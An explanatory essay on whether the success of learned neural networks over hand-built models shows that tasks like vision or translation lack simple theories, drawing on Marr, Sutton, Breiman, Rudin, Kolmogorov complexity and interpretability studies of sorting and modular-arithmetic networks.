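# Does the success of learned models over hand-built ones show that their tasks lack simple theories?

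## Two kinds of theory, and what the success of learning is said to show

For several decades, people who wanted a computer to recognise speech, translate a sentence or play a board game mostly built models by hand, supplying the rules, features or equations themselves. Learned models have since overtaken hand-built ones in speech, vision, translation and games. A learned model's behaviour comes mainly from numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data, or to games that the program plays against itself. Some people conclude that there was never a simple theory of translation or vision to find, because decades of expert effort produced worse models than fitting numbers did, while others conclude only that nobody found one.

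A simple theory here is a description that predicts or solves the task to a stated accuracy and is short enough for a person to grasp. The inference from success is the step from "learned models beat hand-built ones at this task" to "this task has no simple theory". Judging whether that step holds requires some background on what learned models are.

Most of them are neural networks. A neural network is a large formula that turns one list of numbers into another: the brightness of each pixel in a photograph goes in, say, and a score for "cat" and a score for "dog" come out. The formula consists of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. These weights are the network's parameters, and they hold whatever the network has learned. They usually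 start as small random numbers, as *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) explains, so an untrained network outputs nonsense. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output lies from the desired one, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. Then it moves each weight a little in the helpful direction:

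new weight = old weight − step size × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

After enough repetitions the network does the task, often on inputs that were not in the training data.

Programmers write this procedure and choose the layout of the layers, but they do not write the weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Networks have grown since then, and Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) lists 675 billion parameters for the company's largest language model. Anyone with the file can read every parameter and still not know how the model works.

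### Marr's two types

The vocabulary for asking whether a task has a theory is older than the success of these networks. In a short essay in *Artificial Intelligence* on what should count as a result in the field, Marr (1977) divided the solution of any information-processing problem into two parts. The first, which Marr called the theory of the computation, explains what the computation is and why it is the right one. The second is an algorithm, which specifies how to carry the computation out. Many algorithms can serve one theory, and the choice between them usually depends on the hardware.

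His example was the Fourier transform, which takes a signal, such as a recorded chord, and gives the strength of each frequency in it. A one-line formula defines the transform, but there are several quite different ways to compute it. The Fast Fourier Transform does the job serially on a digital computer, and an arrangement of lenses and coherent light does it in parallel, but the theory is the same for both. Marr added that when a still faster algorithm came along, it revealed nothing new about the nature of Fourier analysis. He also prized theories of this kind because their independence from the algorithm means that, like a theorem, they have to be found only once.

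A problem that can be divided in this way has what Marr called a Type 1 theory. Stating the problem's goal is not enough to provide one. "Take the opponent's king" gives the goal of chess but leaves out almost everything that playing it involves. Marr offered no formal test for when a theory is adequate, and compared the judgement to deciding whether a piece of mathematics amounts to a substantial new theorem.

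He saw no reason why every problem should have such a theory. Sometimes many processes solve a problem together, and their "interaction is its own simplest description". That is a Type 2 theory, and his leading candidate was protein folding. A simplified account of such a problem has to leave something out, and almost everything left out matters at some point.

Marr qualified this division in a footnote. Physics often comes in natural modules, he wrote, so under normal conditions one can study electrical interactions and ignore gravity. Other processes involve several kinds of interaction at once, with roughly equal importance, and some lie in between. The two types are therefore the ends of a spectrum. This matters for any argument about whether a task has a simple theory, because a short theory may cover most of a task but miss many details.

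Marr then warned that one can never be quite sure whether a problem has a Type 1 theory, because "failure to find one does not mean that it does not exist". Producing a clean theory that works settles the question, but a large, clumsy program that works leaves open whether a simple theory lies underneath it. Marr explained that researchers lose such theories because writing any concrete program requires hundreds of small administrative decisions, which hide the few that matter most to solving the problem.

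But he thought parts of vision might never yield a simple theory, and he suspected the same of English syntax. He asked for an argument either way. He wrote that when a researcher offers no clean theory, one should ask what evidence suggests that none exists and, separately, how well the proposed mechanisms work.

In 1977 the second question was usually the embarrassing one. Marr thought the only possible virtue of a Type 2 theory was that it worked, and most of the big programs of his day performed badly or had never run at all. Learned models do work, but a good score does not by itself answer Marr's first question.

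### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known statement about what the success of learning shows comes from Rich Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning, the branch of the field in which programs learn by trial and reward. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, went through chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision and found the same story in each. He condensed it into four historical observations:

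1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run it plateaus, and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Search means trying very many possibilities, as the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 did. Sutton notes that learning played no big part in that program. He attributes the whole pattern to the falling price of computation, which means that a method that can use more computation will overtake one that depends on what experts know.

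He drew two general points from this record. The first is that general-purpose methods are very powerful if they keep improving as computation grows. That is a claim about engineering, and the four observations are evidence for it.

Sutton's second general point is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. His examples are space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, which he says all belong to an "arbitrary, intrinsically-complex, outside world" whose complexity is endless. He concludes that programmers should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity.

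The four observations are about researchers, their programs and which programs won, but the second point is about minds and, a sentence later, the world. Sutton presents the second point as a lesson of the record, but he gives no separate argument for drawing it from the observations. (It is also surprising that his list includes symmetry, since mathematicians have exact and rather short theories of it. Presumably he means everything a mind has to know about space and objects to get around among them, which is much more than geometry.) His practical advice could hold without the second point, since general learners may be worth building even for a task that has a simple theory, if finding the theory takes longer than waiting for cheaper computers.

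Lillicrap and Kording gave a fuller argument that the complexity comes from the world, based on whether a task can be compressed into a short description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, there is no known compact way to evaluate a position, and any short list of rules leaves out much that would still improve play. They therefore conclude that networks that play Go well "reflect the complexity of the game". They make a similar argument about everyday knowledge. What an adult knows about balloons (rubber or foil, often in the hands of children or clowns) follows from no principle, and a working model of human abilities has to get such information from the world, which is complicated and "(arguably) not compressible".

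This argument is at least about the subject matter, and the balloons are a good example. For Go, however, it starts from the absence of any *known* short description, which is where Marr's warning applies. The paper also notes that many seemingly impossible things have turned out to be possible, and that someone may yet find a compact way to describe trained networks.

The same success can also suggest nearly the opposite conclusion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, borrow an argument that philosophers use to defend the truth of scientific theories. If a network makes accurate predictions about cases it wasn't trained on, it would be a miracle if its inner workings corresponded to nothing real. So a successful network probably contains something like an approximate theory of its task. That people could understand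 this theory is a further claim, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat as a conjecture their field has to assume.

### The task, the solution and the learning process

These authors discuss different kinds of theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate "Domain Theory", which for a network trained on proteins would be the biology of proteins, from "Model Theory", which is always about neural networks. That distinction is mostly sufficient, but Model Theory combines the question of what a particular trained network does with the separate question of how training produced it. Sorting a list of numbers illustrates all three kinds of theory.

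The theory of a task describes the problem itself, independent of any system that solves it. The theory of sorting takes one sentence: the output contains the same numbers as the input, and no number is larger than the one after it. This holds for every list and every method. It is a clear example of a Type 1 theory.

A description of the solution is an account of how one trained network does the task. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. A transformer contains attention layers, in which the network gives a weight to each item it has received so far and combines information from the items according to those weights. These networks had two attention layers, although one is enough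 for sorting in principle. They output the sorted list one number at a time, so at each step they had to find the next larger number in the input.

Every network reached perfect accuracy on lists of the training length. When the researchers then disabled the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while others got almost every list wrong. The two groups differed only in their random initial weights, since the training data came in the same order each time.

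The networks that never needed the second layer also failed on lists longer than 16. They do badly when numbers lie close together, and fail even on a short list of consecutive integers. Random tests would not reveal this, because such lists are rare at length 16. Longer lists drawn from the same range have numbers closer together, and a list that uses the whole range consists entirely of consecutive integers. The networks that used both layers handled these lists almost perfectly. In those networks, the first layer mostly deals with close neighbours and the second with wider gaps. For gaps of ordinary size, the first layer also seems to set an upper limit for the next number, which narrows the range the second has to search.

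So one task with a one-sentence theory has at least two learned solutions, and either takes much longer to describe than the task does. A child can understand what sorting is, but it took eight researchers and many interventions to work out what these very small networks do, and parts of their account are still hypotheses. A trained network also doesn't have to contain one neat method. It may contain a bag of heuristics, many narrow rules that each cover some inputs, and that would also be a fact about the network rather than the task.

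A theory of the learning process explains how training on data produces a network that works, but not what that network computes. The sorting experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues provide a small part of such a theory. When both layers started from weights of the same typical size (0.01), 26% of 100 networks came to depend on the second layer. Raising the starting size in the second layer to 0.013 increased that share to 100%, while raising it in the first layer to 0.012 instead reduced the share to zero. Without referring to the order of numbers, Gatmiry and colleagues suggest a likely reason: larger starting weights produce larger adjustments early on, so the layer with the head start solves the task first.

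Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want a full theory of this sort, which they propose to call "learning mechanics". Its ingredients are the architecture, the data, the measure of error and the rule for updating the weights. It already has some simple regularities. For instance, in the basic training method, doubling both the step size and the number of examples per step while halving the number of steps often leaves the weights following nearly the same path. This rule applies whether the network is learning to recognise dogs or to predict words.

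The three are easy to confuse, partly because the same terms fit more than one of them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that in Marr's own scheme "the algorithm" can mean either the procedure that trains a network or the procedure that the trained network carries out. Some researchers hope to describe a network compactly by its architecture, objective and learning algorithm alone, but that leaves out the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the question of whether a description of how vision works must include all of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

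A complete learning mechanics would not settle whether the task has a simple theory either. Simon and colleagues consider the objection that the field needs a theory of data, not a theory of deep learning, and reply that it needs both. They concede that no one has yet found a simple way to characterise natural data, and they list a theory of such data among their open problems.

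## The inference, step by step

Written out in full, the inference from success has three premises:

1. Learned models beat hand-built ones at the task.
2. If the task had a simple theory, decades of expert work would have found it.
3. If people had found it, a system built on it would have matched the learned models.

Therefore the task has no simple theory.

The argument is valid. Suppose speech recognition, for example, had a simple theory. Then experts would have found it, and someone would have used it to build a recogniser that matched the learned ones. No hand-built recogniser does, so speech recognition has no simple theory. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject or weaken a premise.

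Another argument for the same conclusion is based only on the learned model. The network that does the task is enormously complicated, its complexity must come from somewhere, and the most likely source is the task. Lillicrap and Kording reason this way about Go and balloons. This argument doesn't depend on how hard or how well anyone looked for a theory, so it needs a separate answer.

### What the learned models beat

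It is fairly clear that learned models have beaten hand-built ones, but less clear what kind of theory the hand-built ones represented. Marr wrote in 1977 that most AI programs so far had amounted to Type 2 theories, which have no compact statement behind them. He reviewed some of the best-known programs of the field's first 16 years, including Eliza, which imitated conversation, and Shrdlu, which obeyed typed English commands about toy blocks. He judged each to be either too simple to be interesting as a Type 1 theory or very complex and too weak to take seriously as a Type 2 theory.

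The next generation, the expert systems of the 1980s, was no more compact. Darwiche (2017) recalls in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* that programmers built these systems from rules they worked out in "knowledge engineering" sessions. Their makers claimed that some outdid human experts, particularly in medical diagnosis.

A large rulebook and a neural network are both complicated descriptions. When the network beats the rulebook, the result shows that fitting numbers to data is a better way to produce such descriptions than writing them by hand. To infer that a task lacks a simple theory, we need evidence that learned models beat serious attempts at a *simple* theory, and there have been far fewer contests of that kind.

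The standard for success also changed. According to Darwiche, early researchers judged a translation program by how far it fell short of perfection, and one test was to translate a sentence from English into Russian and back. By 2017, people used machine translation mainly to read foreign web pages and welcomed any translation that gave the gist, so systems were in effect judged by how much better they were than nothing. Darwiche's low opinion of translation quality predates today's language models and is out of date, but the history he describes still matters here because some hand-built systems failed a stricter test than the one learned systems first passed.

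### Whether decades of work would have found a theory

Simon and colleagues address a version of this premise, that competent people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades and would surely have found one by now. They reply that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop, that recent models have produced phenomena nobody could observe before, and that many more people, from more fields, are now looking. Someone who hopes for a theory of speech or vision could give the same replies. Marr gave another reason to expect long failures. If researchers attack a high-level problem before anyone has developed the concepts its theory needs, they will not even formulate the problem correctly.

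In statistics, experts did look for a simple theory, failed to find one, and drew the wrong conclusion. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures, a division Peter Norvig later borrowed for a dispute with Noam Chomsky about grammar. Data modellers assume that a particular equation plus random noise produced the data, and estimate the equation's coefficients. Algorithmic modellers treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and himself in the second. He thought simple equations usually lost accuracy on data from complex systems, and concluded that accuracy and simplicity conflict in general, which he called the Occam dilemma.

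Breiman's main evidence came from decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. A random forest, which he invented, grows perhaps 100 trees with some randomness in each and combines their votes. On a test set of 5,000 letters, a single tree misclassified 12.4% and a forest 3.4%. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

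This is a small example of the inference from success, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) identifies the gap in it. The single trees came from CART, a 1984 program that picks its questions by rules of thumb and never optimises the whole tree. CART had failed to find small, accurate trees, and Breiman wrote as if none existed. According to Rudin, current algorithms find such trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, and can list every good one. No expert could have done that on a 1984 computer.

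Rudin also gives a positive argument that simple models should often exist, starting from an observation of Breiman's. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many of the equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error, though each gives a different account of which variables matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people tell different stories about one incident. He used it to argue against the data modellers, who could not know which equation described how nature produced the data.

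Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr drew a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), that if a huge number of models do about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. Each possible model can be treated as a point in a space where similar models are close together. If the good models fill a large region, then a model in that region that traces a complicated curve has many good neighbours, and some of them will trace smoother curves. The proof needs assumptions, chiefly that a simple family of models can approximate the complicated family well enough. Rudin explains that noise makes the region large, because when outcomes are partly random, extra detail in a model doesn't improve its predictions of new cases.

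Practical evidence supports this. Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and records of underground equipment, some dating from the 1880s. No complicated method improved on logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, had reported a similar result in a published comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

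Unfortunately for anyone who hopes to extend the argument to speech or vision, it covers only noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and Rudin names vision and language as the non-noisy problems that very complex networks dominate. Breiman's own results fit this distinction fairly well. On diabetes data, where even the forest got 24.2% of cases wrong, the single tree did barely worse at 25.3%, whereas on letters the forest removed nearly three-quarters of the errors. (Breast cancer is a less tidy case, since there the forest halved an already small error.)

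So the abundance of good models gives no reason to expect a simple one for translation or vision. It gives no reason to rule one out either, since sorting a list involves no noise and has a one-sentence theory. The objection to Breiman's reasoning about CART does carry over. People's failure to find a theory partly reflects their limited time, computers and concepts.

### Whether a system built on the theory would have won

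A theory can be correct and complete but of little help in building anything. The theory of factoring fits in one sentence: find the prime numbers whose product is the given number. Anybody can check an answer by multiplying, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor an arbitrary thousand-digit number in reasonable time. If someone trained a network that often guessed the factors, it would beat every hand-built program, even though the task has a simple and complete theory.

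A theory can also be right about most cases and fail on the rest. Marr gave an example from vision, Béla Julesz's proposal that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only if they differ in certain statistics, roughly how bright their points are and how the brightness of pairs of points is related. Marr called this a clean Type 1 theory that fitted much of the data. But Julesz himself found patterns that people cannot tell apart even though they differ in these statistics. Marr's replacement was a set of grouping processes with messy details and some seemingly arbitrary preferences. If the two accounts are compared by error rate, the messy one should win as long as it handles the exceptions.

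That is a serious problem for the premise, because two good models both get the easy cases right and the exceptions decide the contest. A theory that handles 90% of cases may exist even though a network handles 97%. The most that the network's victory can show is that no simple theory reaches 97%, so the conclusion means little until someone names an accuracy. (Economists who study human choices have a way of measuring how much of the predictable part a theory leaves unexplained.)

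### How far the evidence should move an opinion

The premises about finding a theory and building on it are plausible, but neither is certain. That makes the argument one about probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives its form:

odds of no simple theory, after the evidence = odds before × P(learned models win, if there is no simple theory) ÷ P(learned models win, if there is one)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, learned models are equally likely to beat hand-built ones whether or not the task has a simple theory, so their success should not change anyone's view on whether it has one.

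The following numbers are invented. Someone begins at even odds that a task has a simple theory. If it has none, learned models have a 90% chance of winning (not 100%, because a good rulebook sometimes wins without any theory behind it). If there is a simple theory, people have a 50% chance of finding it in the time available, and then an 80% chance of using it to build a system that does at least as well as learned models. The chance that both happen is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which leaves learned models a 60% chance of winning. If learned models do win, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so even odds become 3 to 2, or a 60% probability, that the task has no simple theory.

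That is a small shift for such a famous set of victories. Other guesses give very different results:

| Chance that people find the theory | Chance that a system built on it keeps up | Chance that learned models win although a theory exists | Resulting probability of no simple theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 92% | 49% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 19% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

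The bottom row shows the numbered argument taken literally. In the top row, where the theory is hard to find, the learned model's success is no evidence that the task lacks a simple theory. Two people can therefore agree on the whole history of a task and still disagree about what it shows, if they differ on how easy a simple theory would have been to find.

Each win for a learned model is evidence about a different task, so listing more of them, as Sutton's essay does, adds little to the case about any one task. A win at Go, for example, is little evidence about whether speech has a simple theory. Multiplying the ratios from four wins, at 1.5 each, would give odds of about 5 to 1 for a general claim about all such tasks, but only if the failures of hand-built models were independent. They were not, since researchers with similar training and similar computers failed in the same decades.

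### Whether the network's complexity comes from the task

The second route does not depend on this history, and measurements support it. Researchers have tried to shrink networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, for instance by training a small network to imitate a large one. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that these efforts could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. They added that people cannot understand even the compressed networks, or the much simpler ones that read handwritten characters. If nobody can make the network small, perhaps the task itself is complex.

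But a working network shows only that the task needs a description no longer than the network itself. Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks were far more complicated than sorting is. Different networks can also solve the same problem in different ways. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on simple data with three variables, starting from new random weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. The task was the same every time, so the differences among the 32 solutions cannot come from it.

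So it makes sense to examine what the successful networks have in common. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* suggests that, because only certain sets of weights perform well, those sets may share essential properties that would allow a shorter description. Simon and colleagues collect some evidence of shared properties. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models, although how similar depends heavily on the measure used. Simon and colleagues think that the shared part may come from the structure of the data, and that it should have a simpler description than any single network. If they are right, networks partly reflect their tasks, but the size of any one network makes its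 task look more complicated than it is.

Darwiche draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same successes. Researchers already knew that a neural network could in principle represent any relation between inputs and outputs. In his view, they now learned that the functions behind certain vision, speech and language tasks were "simple enough to allow compact representations", which computers could evaluate quickly and estimate from the available data.

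There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels. An arbitrary rule for labelling each one "cat" or "not cat" would need a list of 10^30 labels, too many for any computer to store or any training set to include. Real photographs are far larger, yet a network with a few million weights labels them well. The real rule must therefore have a great deal of structure. Simon and colleagues make a related point from a theorem that no learning method can generalise on completely arbitrary data.

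But "compact" in Darwiche's sense means small enough for a computer. A description of 100,000 numbers qualifies, though nobody could grasp it. His reading is therefore compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's. The success of learning rules out absurdly long descriptions, but a task's description could still be anywhere from one page to many millions of numbers long. Darwiche proposed that researchers catalogue these functions and work out how large a network each one needs, as computer scientists have done for functions of true-or-false variables. Such a catalogue would be much better evidence about a task than a network's success over hand-built models.

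Lillicrap and Kording look for a compact description of the learning process rather than of the trained network. They consider whether trained networks and brains might still be summarized at some middle level, as a gas is by its temperature and pressure. They doubt it, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life.

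Simon and colleagues also predict that the theory will be about the training process, and they invite anyone who doubts the difficulty of the alternative to write down a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values. These may be good reasons for scientists to study training, but a short recipe for producing a cat recogniser is not a description of what distinguishes pictures of cats.

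### Whether anyone could prove that no short description exists

The evidence so far has been indirect, and a proof that a task has no short description would be better. Kolmogorov complexity gives the length of the shortest description an exact definition. For a string of symbols, it is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints the string and stops. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A million fair coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs to print more of them.

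So nearly all long strings are complex. But in the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof) that proves only true statements has a bound above which it cannot prove the complexity of any particular string. Suppose a system could prove that some string's complexity exceeds a million bits. Then a program could go through all the system's proofs in order, stop at the first one that reaches such a conclusion, and print the string. The program has to contain the axioms, the rules, some bookkeeping and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. Suppose it comes to 10,000 bits. This 10,000-bit program would then print a string that, according to the proof, no program of up to a million bits can print. That is a contradiction, so the system has no such proof.

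Producing a short description proves that one exists. The claim that no short exact description exists can be true but unprovable for lengths above the bound. Marr's warning about failed searches therefore seems to apply to researchers in any period, not only those of his day.

The theorem applies much less directly to the theories people argue about in vision or language, because these don't have to reproduce every detail of the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. An exact record of a million tosses takes about 880,000 bits, but the theory of the coin fits on one line and predicts the tosses as well as anything can. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. If a table lists thousand-digit numbers in a simple order with their prime factors, it has low complexity, because a short program would eventually print it. But that program would take far too long to run.

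Chaitin's bound also doesn't rule out proving that a limited class of theories contains no good one. Rudin describes algorithms that can list every small decision tree that reaches a required accuracy on a dataset, so an empty list would prove that no tree of that size does. Even without a proof, evidence could convince scientists that a task has no simple theory, just as they accept many other claims that nobody can prove from axioms.

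A short description might still be useless to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression, but point out that a zip file does not obviously help anyone understand the original. They also consider "alien concepts", which a network relies on but nobody could translate into human terms. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts matter little. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system like a neural network that generalises; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms apply to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They do not argue that either form is true, but present the principle as an assumption that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of networks, needs in order to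 succeed.

Even the strong form would not provide a simple theory of vision or translation. It concerns what trained networks do, and it allows people memory aids, good explanations and as much time as they need. On those terms, a person could understand every entry in a very long rulebook.

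## Arithmetic and planetary orbits

Addition and the motion of one planet around a star both have simple theories, so networks trained on these tasks test the argument that a complicated network must reflect a complicated task. They do not test whether a task lacks a simple theory when learned models outperform hand-built ones, because learned models do not outperform hand-built ones here. A pocket calculator, for example, already adds correctly.

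### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1 because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). With 113 in place of 12, the numbers run from 0 to 112. The theory of the task is to add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network soon got every training question right but did badly on the others. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers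 call this delayed jump grokking.

The network has more than 220,000 weights, but Nanda and colleagues found that its method has three steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle, and store the angle as its cosine and sine.
2. Combine the two angles, x and y, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. Give each candidate answer, at angle z, the score cos(x + y − z), and choose the candidate with the highest score.

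On the clock, for example, each hour covers 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The identities then give 0.87 and 0.5, which are the cosine and sine of 30°. Candidate 1 is also at 30°, so it scores cos 0° = 1. Its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. The network doesn't need to subtract 12, because 390° and 30° are the same direction.

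With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network instead uses five circles, on which neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of these steps apart, or between about 45° and 166°. It then adds up the scores from all five. A wrong answer can score well on one circle, but not on all of them. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and an answer off by one would get about −2.

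Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation in several ways. The network produces about 1.4 million scores (113 candidate answers for each of the 12,769 questions), and a weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation among them. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network with formulas that each use a single circle, and accuracy did not change. When they kept only the waves belonging to the five circles in the final scores, the network's error fell by 70%. When they removed the parts of the middle units' activity that carry those waves, the network did worse than random guessing.

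So a network of this size can have a description that fits on a page. That description is still longer and much odder than the theory of the task, because it uses cosines, which addition doesn't require.

For the first 1,400 passes, the same network memorised the training answers and made no use of the five circles. Over the next 8,000 passes it built up the circular method while keeping the memorised answers, which it then lost between passes 9,400 and 14,000. Nanda and colleagues attribute this change to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The circular method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never made this change without weight decay or something like it. Someone who examined the network after 1,400 passes would have found a partial table of answers and might have concluded that addition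 has no rule.

### Whether every network finds the same method

Other networks seem to add differently. For *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained many small transformers on addition mod 59. They gave the name "the Clock" to the method that Nanda's group had found. It requires multiplying terms such as cos x and cos y, which attention layers can do. In networks with weak or no attention, they found another method, the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

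On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1, as do 11 and 2, and 5 and 8. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction 15° from the centre. The midpoint between 11 and 2 lies in the same direction but farther out, and the midpoint between 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. All the pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore only needs to identify the midpoint's line, which it can do with absolute values instead of multiplication.

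The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. Networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and three circles answered 91.4%.

Zhong and colleagues could push a network towards either method by adjusting how much its attention varied with the input. But of the one-layer networks that solved the task perfectly, only 34% passed a strict test for arranging their numbers in circles. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later analysis.

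Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one network of each kind from the files Zhong and colleagues had published. They examined the units that use the same circle as a group, instead of one at a time. In both networks these units formed the same flat disc of midpoints, which accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their inputs. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

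McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a looser description that covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number below 91 leaves both remainders. Similarly, each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. McCracken and colleagues call the method approximate because the sets in the networks don't have sharp boundaries. The number of circles that a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks share one method at this level of description, but there may be several at the level of individual operations, and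 researchers still disagree about this.

A network's method can also look complicated because researchers analyze it with the wrong tool. When small networks learned multiplication with a modulus, earlier analyses found waves of every frequency in them, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that so many frequencies appear because the numbers are arranged in their usual order. In multiplication mod 7, each nonzero number can be written as a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² (9 leaves a remainder of 2) and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves 5, just as 12 does. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be doing addition on a clock.

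Marr's warning about failed searches evidently applies to descriptions of a trained network too. Circles also appear in other kinds of model. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator trained on modular sums with the numbers shown as pictures.

### Ordinary sums in language models

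A small network trained only on sums may not be a good guide to a language model, which picks up arithmetic while learning to predict text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the language models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the parts that produce the answer.

To find them, the researchers ran a prompt, replaced the activity of one part of the model with its activity on a different sum, and measured how much the answer changed. When they replaced the activity of the parts that hardly mattered with averages, Llama3-8B kept 96% of its performance on these prompts. Most of the computation happened in the second half of the model, where about 200 units in each layer (1.5%) were enough for each of the four operations.

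Most of these units follow crude rules. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, several units each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score. The researchers wrote a program that compares the problems a unit responds to with the problems a rule covers, and it matched 91% of the important units to at least one rule.

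Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether the rules produce the model's answers. When they switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. Accuracy fell no further because several other rules apply to each sum. When they switched off units from many of the rules that apply to a given sum, accuracy fell much more. They conclude that the models use what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than following one algorithm or memorising all the answers.

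The sums the model got wrong had more applicable rules on average than the sums it got right, but those rules added less in total to the score of the right answer. There was also no sign of a neater method earlier in training. Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages, and the bag of rules was already the main mechanism in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic.

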